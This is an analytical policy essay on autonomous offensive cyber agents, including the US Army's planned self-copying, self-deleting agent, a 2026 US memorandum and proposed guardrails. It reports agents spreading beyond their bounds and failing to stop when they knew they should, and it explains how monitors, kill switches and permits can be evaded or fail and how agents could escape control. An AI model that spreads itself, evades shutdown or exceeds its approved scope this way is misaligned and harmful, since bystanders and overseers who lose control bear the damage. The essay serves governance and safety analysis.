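| Work in air-gapped networks | Public event page | Any assured contact with the agent |
| Copies for other kinds of device | Public slides | A known number of machines to check |
| As few reports home as possible | Documents obtained by The Intercept | A full log and timely warning |
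| Self-deletion after the job | Documents obtained by The Intercept | Evidence of what the agent did |

In one example from the public slides, the software starts on a laptop, searches the local network and produces versions of itself that can run on a Windows PC, an iPad and an Apple desktop. A question-and-answer document obtained by The Intercept says offensive missions are the main focus and defines neutralising a target as disabling or deleting it. Operators could set triggers beforehand that determine what the agent attacks and where.

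All of this describes what the Army wants. The command developed the plan with its technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies presented their ideas in early October, and the assessment team chose one on 8 October. The nonprofit said a contract would follow but has not named the winner.

The slides gave a prototype date of about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. With no contract by mid-October, that date looked very optimistic. If a contract were signed at the end of October, the same six months would put the prototype in late April 2027. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, it is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including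 one about how it would prevent unintended damage.

A working prototype might also do much less than the Army requested. An agent in an air-gapped network cannot call a large model in a distant data centre, so it has to carry a model with it or find one there. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions experiments in which Anthropic found that agents could set up a model on new hardware and replicate across a network. These results make self-copying plausible, but a model small enough for a tablet would probably have worse judgement than the ones that attacked outsiders in July.

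### The forward-deployed agent

An agent that runs inside the target's network can exchange data with its targets without a standing connection to its operator, much as DARPA's machines attacked one another inside an air gap. Something must still carry the agent into that network. Once it is there, the operator's own systems are safer than they would be behind a relay. If the agent holds no passwords for those systems and has no route to them, an adversary who hijacks it cannot use it to reach the operator.

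An agent that avoids sending messages makes everyone else less safe, because the operator can no longer intervene. An approval gate works only if the agent can request approval and wait for the answer, which such an agent can rarely do. In an air-gapped network, it may be unable to ask at all. The commander can approve the mission before it starts, but that approval has to cover every machine the agent will find.

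Recalling an agent presents the same problem. Shutting down the operator's own servers does not stop an agent that carries its own model. A stop message might reach online copies, but it will not reach one on a disconnected machine or a switched-off laptop.

The operator could make every copy stop after two weeks, without needing a connection, by building an expiry date into the harness, outside the model's control. This would be a sensible precaution, but it would limit only how long the damage could continue. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers. An agent that can write and install new software might also produce a copy without the timer, perhaps by mistake while adapting the program to another device.

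The devices named in the slides make the boundary of the target network even less reliable, because people take laptops and tablets home, to hotels and to other offices. A copy on a ministry employee's iPad could be on a hospital's network the next morning because the employee had an appointment there. The agent would need to notice that the network had changed and stop, without being able to ask anyone.

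Self-deletion could limit such accidents and help to hide the agent's code, but it has to work on every copy, because the adversary needs only one. If each of 300 copies has a 99 percent chance of deleting itself, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 95 percent. The target's routine backups may also preserve a copy of an agent that did delete itself.

Deletion also removes evidence that the operator would want. If a water company's computers fail during the operation, investigators on both sides may be unable to tell whether the agent was responsible. The operator could have the agent send back a short record before deletion, but this would reveal the agent's presence, and the operator would have to rely on the agent's own account.

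An adversary who captures a copy of the agent can run it repeatedly on a cyber range, learn what fools it and perhaps give it new targets. Encryption offers limited protection because the model has to be readable on the machine where it runs. To keep its best weights secret, the operator might use a model that anyone can download, but the adversary could then prepare traps for that model before the agent arrived.

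Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said the Army plans to use AI deception of this kind to lure attackers away from its most valuable systems and make them waste their computing budget. An adversary could do the same to ECHOTRIBBLE, and the Army would be unlikely to notice if the agent rarely reported back.

### Stuxnet, NotPetya and an agent that chooses its route

States have already released cyber weapons they could not fully control. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread far beyond their targets without needing a link to their operators. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, attributes Stuxnet to the United States and reports that its spread led to strict rules on cyber weapons. Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified order from President Barack Obama, required steps such as high-level White House meetings before US Cyber Command could attack.

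Those programs spread by methods their makers had chosen in advance. A careful reviewer could tell from the code which kinds of machine they would infect, although not how many. An agent chooses its route based on what it finds, such as a password in an email or a contractor's link to another company. Two copies might choose different routes through the same network. Tests on a range would therefore show the operator only some of what the agent might do.

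An agent is also harder to stop by repairing the weakness it used, because it can look for another. OpenAI's agents found a new way through the package store within about a day after it went back into service.

In principle, an agent could also be much safer than NotPetya, which had no means of recognising a hospital. An agent can read the name on a server, understand what the organisation does and leave. If agents did this reliably, using them instead of self-spreading weapons like NotPetya would protect bystanders.

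William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that current models have the necessary judgement. Tom's Hardware quotes him comparing them with a 19-year-old Marine, whom people trust with a loaded weapon because he knows enough about the world to see when he shouldn't use it. Marcellino says publicly available AI lacks this understanding. Incidents in company tests suggest a slightly different problem, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 often had the knowledge they needed to stop but did not reliably act on it.

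Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, worries that the agent might go through an American water utility, because the adversary had set up its own control systems there, and take the utility down on the way. The triggers in the Army's documents would not necessarily prevent this. They specify what to attack and where, but an agent could obey them and still damage other organisations before it reached the right server.

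An operator could limit the agent's route, for example by forbidding it to leave a particular organisation's network. The agent would then have to work out where that network ends, which is difficult when organisations share contractors, cloud services and private address ranges. A stricter rule could confine the agent to machines the operator had already identified. This would protect bystanders much better but would rule out the exploration that makes an autonomous agent useful.

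David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, objects to building autonomous systems to "neutralise threats". GeekWeek's *USA chce AI do cyberataków na wrogów*, a Polish news article, reports that he considers this extremely dangerous given the known limits of current methods. His objection would still apply if ECHOTRIBBLE did not work as planned, because a weak agent that copies itself well but understands its surroundings badly might be worse for bystanders than a stronger one.

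### The Army's case for speed

Army leaders fear that human defenders will be too slow. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes an exercise the Army held in April with executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Participants worked through an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific to see how AI agents could help against continuous cyberattacks. Pugh later described the problem as thousands of autonomous attacks arriving at once. He argues that hostile groups will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts, so fear should not stop the Army from using it too.

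Project Griffin would let agents respond to intruders on the Army's own network, within limits that people set. DefenseScoop quotes Pugh as saying that the agents might eventually respond without a human operator. The Army received 108 submissions for the project and planned to make two awards on 16 October. Eubank still thought it was an open question whether people were ready to let an agent act.

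OpenAI's slow response to the attack on its research network supports the argument for faster defence. Automatically disconnecting a few machines soon after the first alert could have prevented much of the damage. If the alert had been false, staff could have reconnected them.

The argument for speed is weaker for offence, because a state usually chooses when to attack. Speed becomes more important once defenders respond automatically or a war begins. But in those situations a mistaken agent could also harm many bystanders before anyone noticed, and disconnecting a foreign hospital is harder to reverse than disconnecting a laptop on an Army base.

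Speed is also only part of the reason ECHOTRIBBLE lacks oversight. The Army wants the agent to stay hidden and to work where the Army cannot contact it, so the agent would have to act alone even if it were slow. Pugh's point that adversaries will use AI anyway may justify building capable agents, but it does not show that the Army gains by giving up control of them, particularly when a captured copy could help those adversaries.

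### The control deficit

Dotterrer and colleagues, researchers at the Army's cyber institute at West Point, call the wider problem a "control deficit", a growing gap between what AI agents can do and people's means of using them responsibly. They divide it into technical weaknesses, lack of trust between people and agents, inadequate rules, and the danger that adversaries will use the same technology. The paper gives their own views, not Army policy.

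They argue that these problems reinforce one another. Operators do not trust agents they cannot understand or protect from manipulation, so organisations delay using them and gain little experience. Rules written without that experience are likely to be too strict or too loose. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the technology, which pressures everyone to deploy agents before anyone has solved the technical problems.

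Some of the technical evidence is already out of date. Dotterrer and colleagues cite GPT-5.2 Codex, which failed every test on a benchmark of long, multi-stage operations, but GPT-6.2 Astra later completed all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardest range. Their point about consistency has held up better. A real attacker often gets only one chance at a step before the defenders react, and Dotterrer and colleagues knew of no benchmark that measured whether an agent could weigh a result against the risk of exposing its operator. The rest of the control deficit becomes more urgent as agents become more skilled, because people have to supervise agents that can do more.

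For offensive operations, they recommend that people direct the mission and agents carry out the tactical work. They acknowledge that checking every action would lose the agents' speed advantage, and that checking too rarely would let errors build up. Task Force Lexington broadly follows this advice. ECHOTRIBBLE's "minimal human oversight" goes against it, if the Army means the phrase literally.

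They also recommend a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, which says an agent should not have access to private data, read untrusted material and be able to take consequential actions all at once. Lexington's agents already work among private Army data, and hunting for intruders means reading material that intruders may have written. Human approval limits the agents' ability to take consequential actions. If the command loosens its limits until agents can act without approval, it will break the rule on its own network, even if no agent has ever done anything it shouldn't.

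From the operator's point of view, a forward-deployed agent could come closer to obeying the rule, because it need not carry any of the operator's private data except its orders and its own code. But the rule is meant to reduce harm to whoever owns the private data. Data on the target's network may belong to a hospital or a contractor's other customers, and for them all three conditions would still be present.

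Lexington at least gives the Army a way to break the cycle of distrust and inexperience, because people can watch the agents, learn which mistakes they make and write better rules. The Army would learn far less from ECHOTRIBBLE, because an agent that rarely reports back and then deletes itself leaves almost nothing to study. After ten apparently successful missions, the command might know that ten targets had stopped working but not how many other networks the agents had entered.

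## The US memorandum of August 2026 and proposed rules for state hacking agents

An agent that works alone in an adversary's network, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, has to rely on the orders it received before it went in. Much therefore depends on who may give those orders and what they may approve. In August 2026, President Trump decided both questions for private companies that hack for the government.

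### Who approves an operation and what they may not approve

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted American companies attack foreign criminal groups. A director from the Department of Justice and another from the Department of Homeland Security oversee it. A company proposes an operation and acts only after the directors have reviewed it, consulted each other and approved it in writing. Legally, the operation belongs to the government, and the company works under its supervision.

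The programme covers surveillance operations, which secretly collect information from systems the company has no permission to enter, and effects operations, which disrupt, alter or destroy systems or data. The two categories overlap, because a surveillance operation may include temporary disruption if nobody intends it to cause physical effects or make equipment less usable.

The directors may not approve an operation that leads to a "Critical Outcome". The term covers any action likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text names nobody else in the programme who could approve such an operation.

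The word "likely" allows considerable risk. If each of 100 independent operations had a 2 percent chance of killing someone, no single operation would be likely to kill, but the chance of at least one death would be about 87 percent. Just Security adds that it is hard to calibrate a cyber operation to stay below the threshold for a use of force.

A target can be any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or US interests, unless it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. Under the programme, a group is presumed independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that takes some of its orders from a foreign intelligence service would therefore qualify, and that service might not see an attack on the gang as police work.

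A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, limit the collected information it keeps, and immediately tell the centre that runs the programme. The memorandum's examples of such mistakes all concern Americans or computers in the United States. The text gives foreign bystanders no specific protection, although breaking into a foreign hospital would also exceed the limits of almost any approved operation, and the programme must respect US international obligations.

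The two departments may also require each company to put up a bond of at least 1 million dollars, which the company would lose if it broke its contract. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused about 14 billion dollars in damage, roughly 14,000 times the minimum bond.

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write operating procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 15 October that the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. The procedures do not appear to be public. Parts of them, including the workflow and the method for deciding who counts as a target, have to follow a classified annex and so may stay secret. Soon after the memorandum was published, CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *The Presidential Memo on Combating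 Transnational Cybercrime* that it lacked details that would "make or break the effort".

### What the memorandum leaves unsaid about AI

The public text of the memorandum never mentions AI. It mentions automation only once, where it directs the centre to use automation to streamline the programme. Just Security points out that nothing excludes AI agents from the operations, and says the administration is probably open to using them.

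Other US policies also support the use of AI agents in cyber operations. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted in Just Security. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, released its own strategy in September. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, a legal summary of that document, the bureau is deploying AI tools, including agents, "subject to human review and legal controls". Human review could mean anything from checking every command to reading a weekly summary.

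The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does little to fill the gap. The version issued in January 2023 did not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. A later revision could bring the Army's agents under the directive, but a military directive would not govern a programme that two civilian departments run.

The memorandum's duty to stop works fairly well for human contractors. If an employee realises she is on a hospital's server, she can stop typing, and the intrusion mostly stops too. But an agent running inside the hospital's network on its own copy of a model will continue after its operator stops typing. If the company has lost its link to the agent, it cannot obey the rule and may not even know that the agent has broken it.

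An agent also lengthens the chain of responsibility. The government directs the company, the company directs the agent, and another organisation may have trained the model. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) suggests that contractors may be among the first to use offensive agents, and that this could make it harder to tell an act of state from a commercial experiment.

The directors could remove much of this difficulty by adding one condition to the procedures. They could refuse any operation unless the company shows that it can stop its agent within, say, ten minutes, wherever the agent is. This would rule out agents in air-gapped networks and probably most agents that carry their own model.

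### Eight guardrails for companies that use agents

Just Security proposes eight guardrails in case the programme uses AI. They were written for companies, but a military command could adopt nearly all of them. The table applies each one to an agent that is already inside another network when its link fails or an adversary takes over the link.

| Guardrail | Once the link is cut or hostile |
|---|---|
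| Testing on realistic, secure cyber ranges | Still helps if the tests included a lost link and forged orders |
| Certification by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress | Still stands, but nobody can revise the decision |
| Real-time monitoring | Stops, or shows what the adversary wants the operator to see |
| Built-in means to constrain the agent or shut it down | Work only if they need no message from the operator |
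| Tamper-proof logs | Remain on the adversary's machines, if they survive |
| A narrower set of targets | Holds only as far as the agent can recognise its targets |
| Stronger penalties for companies | Apply later, if anyone finds out what happened |
| Stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits | Has to wait until someone finds out |

The measures that people complete before launch are the most reliable. Measures that let someone watch the agent and intervene mostly fail, although they would be valuable in the many operations where the agent stays behind a relay and the link works.

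Testing could be much more informative than it usually is. An operator could cut the agent's connection halfway through an exercise and record what it does over the next day. In another run, testers could send it a false order to widen its attack. An agent that takes more risks after losing contact should not be deployed where its operator cannot reach it.

Limiting the targets to groups whose disruption is clearly worth the risk may not protect bystanders, because criminals often work from computers they have taken over. OpenAI's agents similarly launched attacks from an application that belonged to another company's customer. An agent might correctly identify a gang's control server and wipe it, even if the server belongs to a dental practice.

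Certification can also become unreliable. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings and the tools it acquires, so one that passes an assessment today may act less safely in another environment next month. An agent that improves its own tools inside a target's network could soon differ a good deal from the one officials certified.

### Shutting down an agent that no message can reach

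The eight guardrails come from a staff member at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by his colleagues Ee, Rosen and others, studies agents that could run a whole campaign by themselves. To meet the threshold, according to Just Security, an agent must be able to carry out operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and cost at least a million dollars. The institute guessed that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, but it made that guess before any model had solved AISI's hardest cyber range.

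Ee and colleagues describe three ways for an operator to lose control. The agent may be misaligned, an adversary may sabotage or subvert it, or several agents may cause failures in one another, as OpenAI's did through their message board. Losing the link between operator and agent makes each problem worse, because the operator cannot correct a misaligned agent, an adversary can work undisturbed on a captured one, and copies inside the target's network may still communicate with each other when the operator cannot reach them.

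The institute proposes two kinds of technical safeguard. For integrity monitoring, the agent carries a second system that regularly checks whether the agent has been tampered with or has drifted from its task. Fail-safe mechanisms disable the agent in an emergency, either through a backdoor that only the operator can use or by having the agent automatically destroy itself when the monitor detects something abnormal.

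A monitor that travels with the agent and can destroy it is the most direct of the technical proposals for dealing with a cut link, but a false alarm could end an operation needlessly. A monitor that checks every ten minutes makes 4,320 checks in a 30-day operation. Even with a false alarm rate of only one in 1,000 checks, the chance of finishing the operation without one would be just over 1 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require a rate of about one in 41,000. It is hard to see how developers could achieve that in a network they have never seen, where almost everything the agent encounters is new. A commander who had lost several operations to false alarms would want a less sensitive monitor.

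The defenders or the agent itself could also switch off the monitor, as they could any filter left on the target's machines.

An operator's backdoor needs a working link and must stay closed to everyone else. Cryptography solves part of this problem. The operator signs a stop order with a secret key that never leaves its own systems, and the agent carries only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An adversary who captures one copy of the agent therefore cannot send valid orders to the others. But the adversary can still block the genuine order or alter the captured copy to obey a different key.

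The operator can instead have the agent stop unless it keeps receiving signed permission to continue, so that a cut link halts it. This is better than a fixed expiry date because the operator can withdraw permission early, but it requires more frequent contact, and each contact gives the defenders a chance to notice the agent. Permits that last an hour require 720 contacts over 30 days. Permits that last a day require only 30, but OpenAI's agents spread through much of Hugging Face's system in about half a day. Defenders can also end the operation simply by disconnecting the network, and the method is useless in an air-gapped one.

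Some states may instead want an agent that attacks when it loses contact. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. An accidental cable fault could also trigger the retaliation.

Ee and colleagues acknowledge that many of these safeguards are immature and need more research before anyone can say whether they work. They also present their proposed defences against hostile agents as starting points, not validated solutions. One reason to expect slow progress, given in a Just Security article based on their report, is that developers build these agents to get past security controls, which include the safeguards themselves. Other states would also have good reason to sabotage the safeguards.

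The article therefore recommends legal and political limits as well. In the United States, high-risk operations with such agents would need executive-level approval and a written risk assessment, as covert action already does. Losing contact with the agent cannot undo that approval. Approval does not help once an agent is in trouble, but it puts the decision with someone who has the authority to refuse the mission. The assessment should cover how the operator would stop the agent and how long it could run out of contact. If the operator could not stop the agent and it could run indefinitely, a senior official is better placed than a junior one to turn the operation down.

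### The Carnegie paper on Europe

In a paper from the European centre of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to shift its attention from products to how agents behave. Under EU rules, systems are mostly tested before they go on sale, but the main danger from an agent arises while it is running, when it encounters hostile text or acquires new permissions. Csernatoni and Pawlak call for continuous monitoring, clear limits, logs, incident reports and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes.

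These measures suit a bank or ministry that runs agents on its own network, where it can disconnect a machine at any time. When an agent operates inside someone else's network, they have the same weakness as the monitoring and shutdown controls in Just Security. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so stricter rules under it would not apply to a member state's hacking agent unless legislators narrowed the exemption.

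Their idea of choke points is more promising against an agent that has escaped its operator. Large operations depend on access to models, cloud computers, hosting and payments, and the companies that provide these services could cut off a hostile agent. They could do this without the agent's cooperation or a link to its operator. This would work well against an agent that calls a commercial model or rents servers, but poorly against one that runs its own model on hijacked machines.

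Csernatoni and Pawlak propose that states accept red lines around civilian infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems, and require political approval for high-risk deployments. The article in Just Security makes a similar proposal. A government that accepts a red line is still bound by it if it loses its link to the agent. But without that link, the agent has to determine for itself whether a server belongs to a hospital, so the red line needs a wide margin. A government that took it seriously would keep its agents out of any network with a known connection to a hospital, and would lose some legitimate targets as a result.

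The paper also raises a problem that American rules would not solve. Offensive operations may pass through European companies' infrastructure, with or without the companies' knowledge, and those companies have duties under European data protection and security law. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, states remain legally responsible for the operations they launch, but an agent that chose its own targets would make it much harder to prove what had happened and who had ordered it.

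### Preparing for an agent that nobody controls

Dubber and Lazar plan for a military agent that has already escaped its operator. Unlike a runaway robot, which soon needs fuel and ammunition, software can copy itself across many networks, so cutting one link or seizing one computer leaves the other copies running. The agent could also split a model among several machines and rebuild the missing parts when defenders removed some of them. They concede that a model split this way would be slow and need a lot of communication, but they see this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state might solve within a few years.

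They argue that defenders may not detect the copies despite the model's size, because defenders have repeatedly failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes, and an agent could install the full model only on idle, powerful machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. These are reasonable grounds for not relying on detection, although a one-time theft is easier to miss than copies that have to keep exchanging data.

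They want essential services to divide their networks into segments, keep paper copies of critical records and make sure people can run equipment by hand. A water company that did this could lose its control computers and still supply water. These measures limit the most dangerous kind of harm, and they do not depend on the link, the agent's judgement or the honesty of the state that released it. They do not stop the agent, and they do little for people whose private data it has copied.

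The cost of precautions such as hand-operated valves falls unfairly on organisations like a foreign water company, while the state that runs the agent gains from its operations. Dubber and Lazar admit that their advice is mostly old and that organisations have neglected it because it is expensive and they trusted their existing defences. Governments that want agents they may be unable to recall have good reason to help pay for these precautions, at least in their own countries.

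Dubber and Lazar also recommend research into ways to disable a rogue agent, such as feeding it corrupted data or luring its copies into an isolated network. A state with its own hacking agents would have reasons both to support and to oppose this research. Any method that reliably disabled a rogue agent would probably also work on one still under the state's control, and sharing the method with hospitals and power companies around the world would also give it to adversaries.

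The proposed rules warn governments not to give hacking agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to control them. The companies in the August programme are vetted and under contract, so this concern applies much less to them. Still, each company that holds a capable agent is another place from which someone could steal it.

Dubber and Lazar reject a ban because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and a state cannot prove which weapons it has without revealing the flaws they exploit. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's tools. They add that a ban would not bind the states and criminals most willing to take risks, and might make defenders complacent. Just Security also calls a ban unlikely to succeed, but argues that weaker limits can still reduce the danger. A state can decide not to release agents it cannot recall, even without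 a treaty or verification that it has complied.

### The argument that rivals will not wait

Restraint puts a state at a disadvantage if other states do not share it. Just Security accepts that America's adversaries "will not wait" to use AI in cyber operations. The White House memorandum describes the scale and speed of American companies as a source of offensive advantage that the government has underused. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended the programme by saying it would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

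Russia's experience in Ukraine gives this view some support. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as the attackers used up their prepared tools. A state with capable agents might have replaced those tools as fast as it used them. In a war, a side that requires a person to approve each step may well lose access to networks it needs if its opponent can replace tools that quickly.

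But an agent's advantages might not serve the state's purpose if the agent is outside its operator's control. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation can make an attacker less likely to achieve a specific goal in a specific system. Agents break in quickly but tend to alert the victim, as OpenAI's did, and the most advanced state hackers depend on deception. The article concedes that human guidance reduces the speed that makes automation attractive. For espionage it is often worth being slower, because a spy who gets in within an hour and is discovered the next day has gained very little.

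If operators lose control of an agent, a rival could also capture and reuse it. An agent that strays into a military network could start a crisis. Just Security describes nuclear command systems as the greatest concern, because a government might have to respond before anyone could explain that the intrusion was a mistake.

This reply is weaker against a state that only wants to cause disruption. Such a state might not care which companies its agent damaged, and if it lost control of the agent, most of the harm would fall on foreigners. A more careful state would be at some disadvantage, but it would not regain much by releasing uncontrollable agents too. It would do better to spend its money on faster defences and on agents that it can direct through a relay.

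Restraint is hardest to justify when a valuable target is on an air-gapped network, where no relay can reach and the alternative may be no operation. Even then, a state can use a fixed program like Stuxnet instead of an agent. Such a program may also spread too far, but its makers can know beforehand what it will do when it arrives.
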